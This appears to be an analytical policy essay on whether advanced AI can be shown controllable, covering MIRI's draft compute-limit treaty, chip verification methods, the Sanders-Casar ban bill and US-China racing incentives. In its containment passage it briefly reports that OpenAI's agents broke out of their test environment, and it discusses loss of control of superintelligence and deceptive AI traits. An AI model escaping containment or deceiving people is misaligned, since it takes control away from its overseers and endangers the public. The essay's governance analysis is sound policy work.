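Researchers can predict some properties of a model before pretraining, such as its loss, but they have no theory that predicts which dangerous abilities it will have. Fermi could read from a graph how many layers remained before the pile became critical, but AI developers have no similar measure of how close a model is to escaping control. The lack of a theory does not rule out showing that human-level AI is safe before it is built, because biologists and drug companies controlled risks with little theory when they had safe tests.

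**Safe small-scale tests.** Amodei expects people to learn a great deal about controlling stronger models from today's models, while Yudkowsky expects them to learn too little. Early reactor work partly supports both views. Small piles were a useful guide to the large one because the same equations applied to both, but they gave slightly too low a value for *k*, and the Chicago pile did not reveal the xenon problem at Hanford.

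**Physical containment.** People can isolate and switch off the computers that run a model, but OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, and a more capable system might be harder to contain. Using an AI also makes containment harder. A factory can keep modified bacteria in a tank and sell only the purified insulin, which chemists can test. An AI's product is often advice, computer code or action in the world, and any of these could cause harm outside the containment.

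Only a few companies can train frontier models, which makes restraint easier than it would be for an ordinary technology. But these companies compete with each other and are spread across more than one country, while a single government ran the Chicago project.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people can repair AI's failures, while Yudkowsky and MIRI think losing control of a superintelligence would be permanent. A failure of human-level AI might be easier to reverse, unless the system soon helped to build something much more capable.

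If Yudkowsky and MIRI are right, the closest precedents are mirror bacteria and the fear that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, because in both cases people could not safely learn from a full trial. Physicists went ahead with the test because they had calculated an upper limit on the danger, which AI researchers do not have. Biologists have held back from making mirror bacteria, but they had less to lose by waiting, because chemists can make mirror medicines without the bacteria. Suleyman and Bostrom disagree about whether more limited AI could similarly replace superintelligence.

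## Whether a ban could hold until control is shown

Biologists have held back from making mirror bacteria without a law to stop them, but nobody was close to making one. AI companies are already competing to build human-level AI and go beyond it, so a ban would have to restrain people who want to go ahead. To last until somebody shows that people can control such a system, the ban would need:

- a line that people can recognise before they cross it
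- a way to detect breaches
- a reason for rivals to comply
- a test for lifting the ban.

A permanent ban, such as the one on chemical weapons, can do without a test for lifting it.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Researchers at MIRI have drafted a detailed agreement between governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would limit the computing power that goes into training a model, counted in single steps of arithmetic:

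| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low enough to rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

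Governments would also locate the specialised chips that AI needs. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one.

Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power. The agreement would therefore ban some research too, while exempting narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

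The coalition would refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out. If it discovered a forbidden project, it would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger measures to disrupt the work.

The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting them, including a record of solving alignment problems over a period of years and agreement that the methods for aligning superintelligence work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. They leave the details open, so governments would still have to decide how much evidence is enough and who judges it.

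They acknowledge that a ban would have serious drawbacks. People would lose some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and a government could abuse its new powers to monitor computers and researchers. They answer the last objection by arguing that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it.

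### The Sanders and Casar bill

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause other advanced AI there until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The bill defines superintelligence broadly enough to include human-level AI.

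The regulator would be a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

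Showing that people can control the technology would not end either measure. The ban on superintelligence is permanent, so a company with excellent evidence of safety would have to persuade Congress to change the law. The pause ends once the department is running and has issued its rules. Those rules could be strict or lax, and the sponsors' summary does not specify how much evidence of control they would require.

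The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies support it. One of them, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games".

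ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, called the proposal "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. This objection applies mainly to the pause. How much is lost would depend on how long the department took to write its rules, and the summary gives no deadline for them.

### Drawing the line

The bill would also outlaw systems well short of superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or using any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which the bill says "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include deceiving people, helping to design weapons and hacking into computers.

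When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said today's models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the bill would ban models that companies are now using. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

This is a strong criticism of the wording. The sponsors could reply that they do want to stop such models, and that the department could let companies remove the dangerous traits. But some traits would be very hard to remove. A model that is good at programming can probably help with AI research, and almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a novelist asks for one. The law would need to specify how strong each ability must be and which test measures it.

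It is also hard to tell in advance whether a model will cross a line based on abilities. A developer may learn only after training a model that it can automate research, and would then already possess an illegal system. Casar now favours a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, and thinks some Republicans might support it. Its drafters would still have to decide how much help from AI is too much, since programmers at AI companies already use models for much of their work.

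Developers can estimate the computing power for a training run before they start it, so it is much easier to tell whether a run would cross MIRI's line. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case. They studied limits on computing power instead because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to use safety cases this way.

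A fixed limit also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would produce a model that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today. To keep capability from rising, governments would have to cut the upper limit to today's lower limit within about four years, and cut the number of chips people could keep unmonitored from 16 to less than one within three years. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

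The ban on research is meant to slow this decline. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop development before AI could automate AI research, because such a system could discover cheaper training methods even if people only used it. That may already be happening. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. An agreement that left today's models in use might therefore need to restrict what people do with them, which Scher and colleagues admit would take more intrusive controls.

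### Checking that others comply

Scher and Thiergart asked how the United States and China could check on each other if both were determined to make an agreement work but neither trusted the other. Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Scher and Thiergart think following chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make the chips and developers are learning to train one model across several sites.

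Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Alternatively, servers around the world could check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key and use it to reply from somewhere else.

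Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. One promising method is to allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer questions, since a thousand-word answer takes up only about six kilobytes. But it would be very inefficient at joining a large training run, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, that could mean about 200 gigabytes at each step. Developers might get around this limit by finding ways to train with less communication.

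| Method | Readiness, as judged in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible immediately, if governments let them in |
| Whistleblowers and interviews with staff | Likely to be effective, with strong precedent |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Chips report their own location | Probably needs better protection against tampering |
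| A secure processor beside each chip records its work | Under two years to design and test one version, which owners could then add to existing chips |
| Inspectors repeat part of the declared work elsewhere | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| A sealed part of the chip proves which model inspectors are testing | Simple versions expected soon, but perhaps not secure against governments |

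Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, but most of the methods they studied needed years of further research. Until those methods are ready, inspectors would need much more physical access, which governments may refuse because AI data centres hold commercial and military secrets.

A ban on research would be harder to check than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work out a better training method with a notebook and a few small experiments. MIRI's draft relies on intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers to detect such research. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar one would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. These inspections could reveal a new method only once somebody used it.

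### Why careful developers might stop first

The most common argument against a ban is that rivals would not obey it. The developers who worry most about losing control are the most likely to stop, and those who worry less would continue. The leading companies are also so close together that a country that stopped alone would soon lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

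A short lead also makes cheating more tempting. A secret project that started six months behind could be ahead by the time inspectors discovered it a year later. The country that had kept its promise might then face a rival with much better weapons and cyberattacks. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and boasted that the United States was leading China by a lot. A leader who believes this has little reason to accept a freeze. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei, even while proposing to slow down, warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk".

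MIRI's draft also leaves chips in place so that people can keep using existing models, which means a country that abandoned the agreement could quickly resume training. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues rejected that option because they wanted people to keep the benefits of current AI.

Sanctions might deter a small country, but neither the United States nor China could easily force the other to comply. An agreement between them would last only if each government preferred it to racing.

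Whether countries would prefer a ban depends heavily on how likely they think they are to lose control of superintelligence. Suppose a country values a world in which neither side builds it at 3, winning the race at 4, a tie at 1 and losing at 0. If people lose control of either country's system, both countries get −6. The table gives the average result for one country at two levels of risk. All these numbers are invented.

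| What happens | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country builds | 3 | 3 |
| It builds and its rival stops | 3.5 | 2 |
| Both build | 0.65 | −0.4 |
| It stops and its rival builds | −0.3 | −1.2 |

If the risk is 5%, each country does better by building whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither built. An agreement would then need penalties as well as inspections. If the risk is 20%, neither country gains by cheating when the other complies. Each does better by stopping if it thinks its rival is more than about 44% likely to stop too, so inspections might be enough if they gave each country that much confidence in the other.

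The calculation assumes that the two governments agree about the risk and that racing does not increase it. If one government puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the less worried one still gains by cheating. If racing makes both sides careless, stopping together becomes more attractive.

### What rivals have in common

Supporters of a ban can accept most of the rivalry argument, as MIRI's researchers do. These researchers agree that a country cannot solve the problem by stopping alone, and conclude that an agreement must cover every country. Winning the race is also worth much less if the winner cannot control what it has built, because a superintelligence that escaped from an American company would threaten Americans as much as anyone.

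Some company leaders say they would slow down if others did. The findings of an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), include statements to this effect from Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, so companies would run a legal risk by arranging a slowdown themselves. Amodei's pacing plan therefore calls for governments to help companies reach such agreements. A law that applied to every company would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

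Sanders and Casar want the United States to stop first and seek international agreements afterwards. Some people in the industry oppose a mandatory pause until such an agreement exists. An American pause might show China that the United States was serious. But if talks took longer than the six months that Scher and colleagues allow, the United States could lose its lead before the two countries agreed.

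The United States and China have at least begun to talk. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the summit, President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. Before the two leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

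Trump and Xi were still far apart when they met in Shenzhen in November. Xi again called for human control, but Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they did agree humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

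None of these steps limits what either country's companies can train, but they resemble the start of MIRI's plan, which would introduce the agreement in stages, beginning with openness and trust-building measures. An incident channel could help both governments notice a shared danger, and common testing methods would make it easier to agree on what counts as a dangerous model. But Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries' belief in AI's competitive value makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

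Chips are a particular obstacle. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the United States and China remain divided over AI chips and export controls. Scher and Thiergart favour export controls partly because an agreement is easier to verify if fewer countries have large numbers of chips. But the United States also uses the controls to stay ahead of China, so Chinese leaders have good reason to see them as part of the race.
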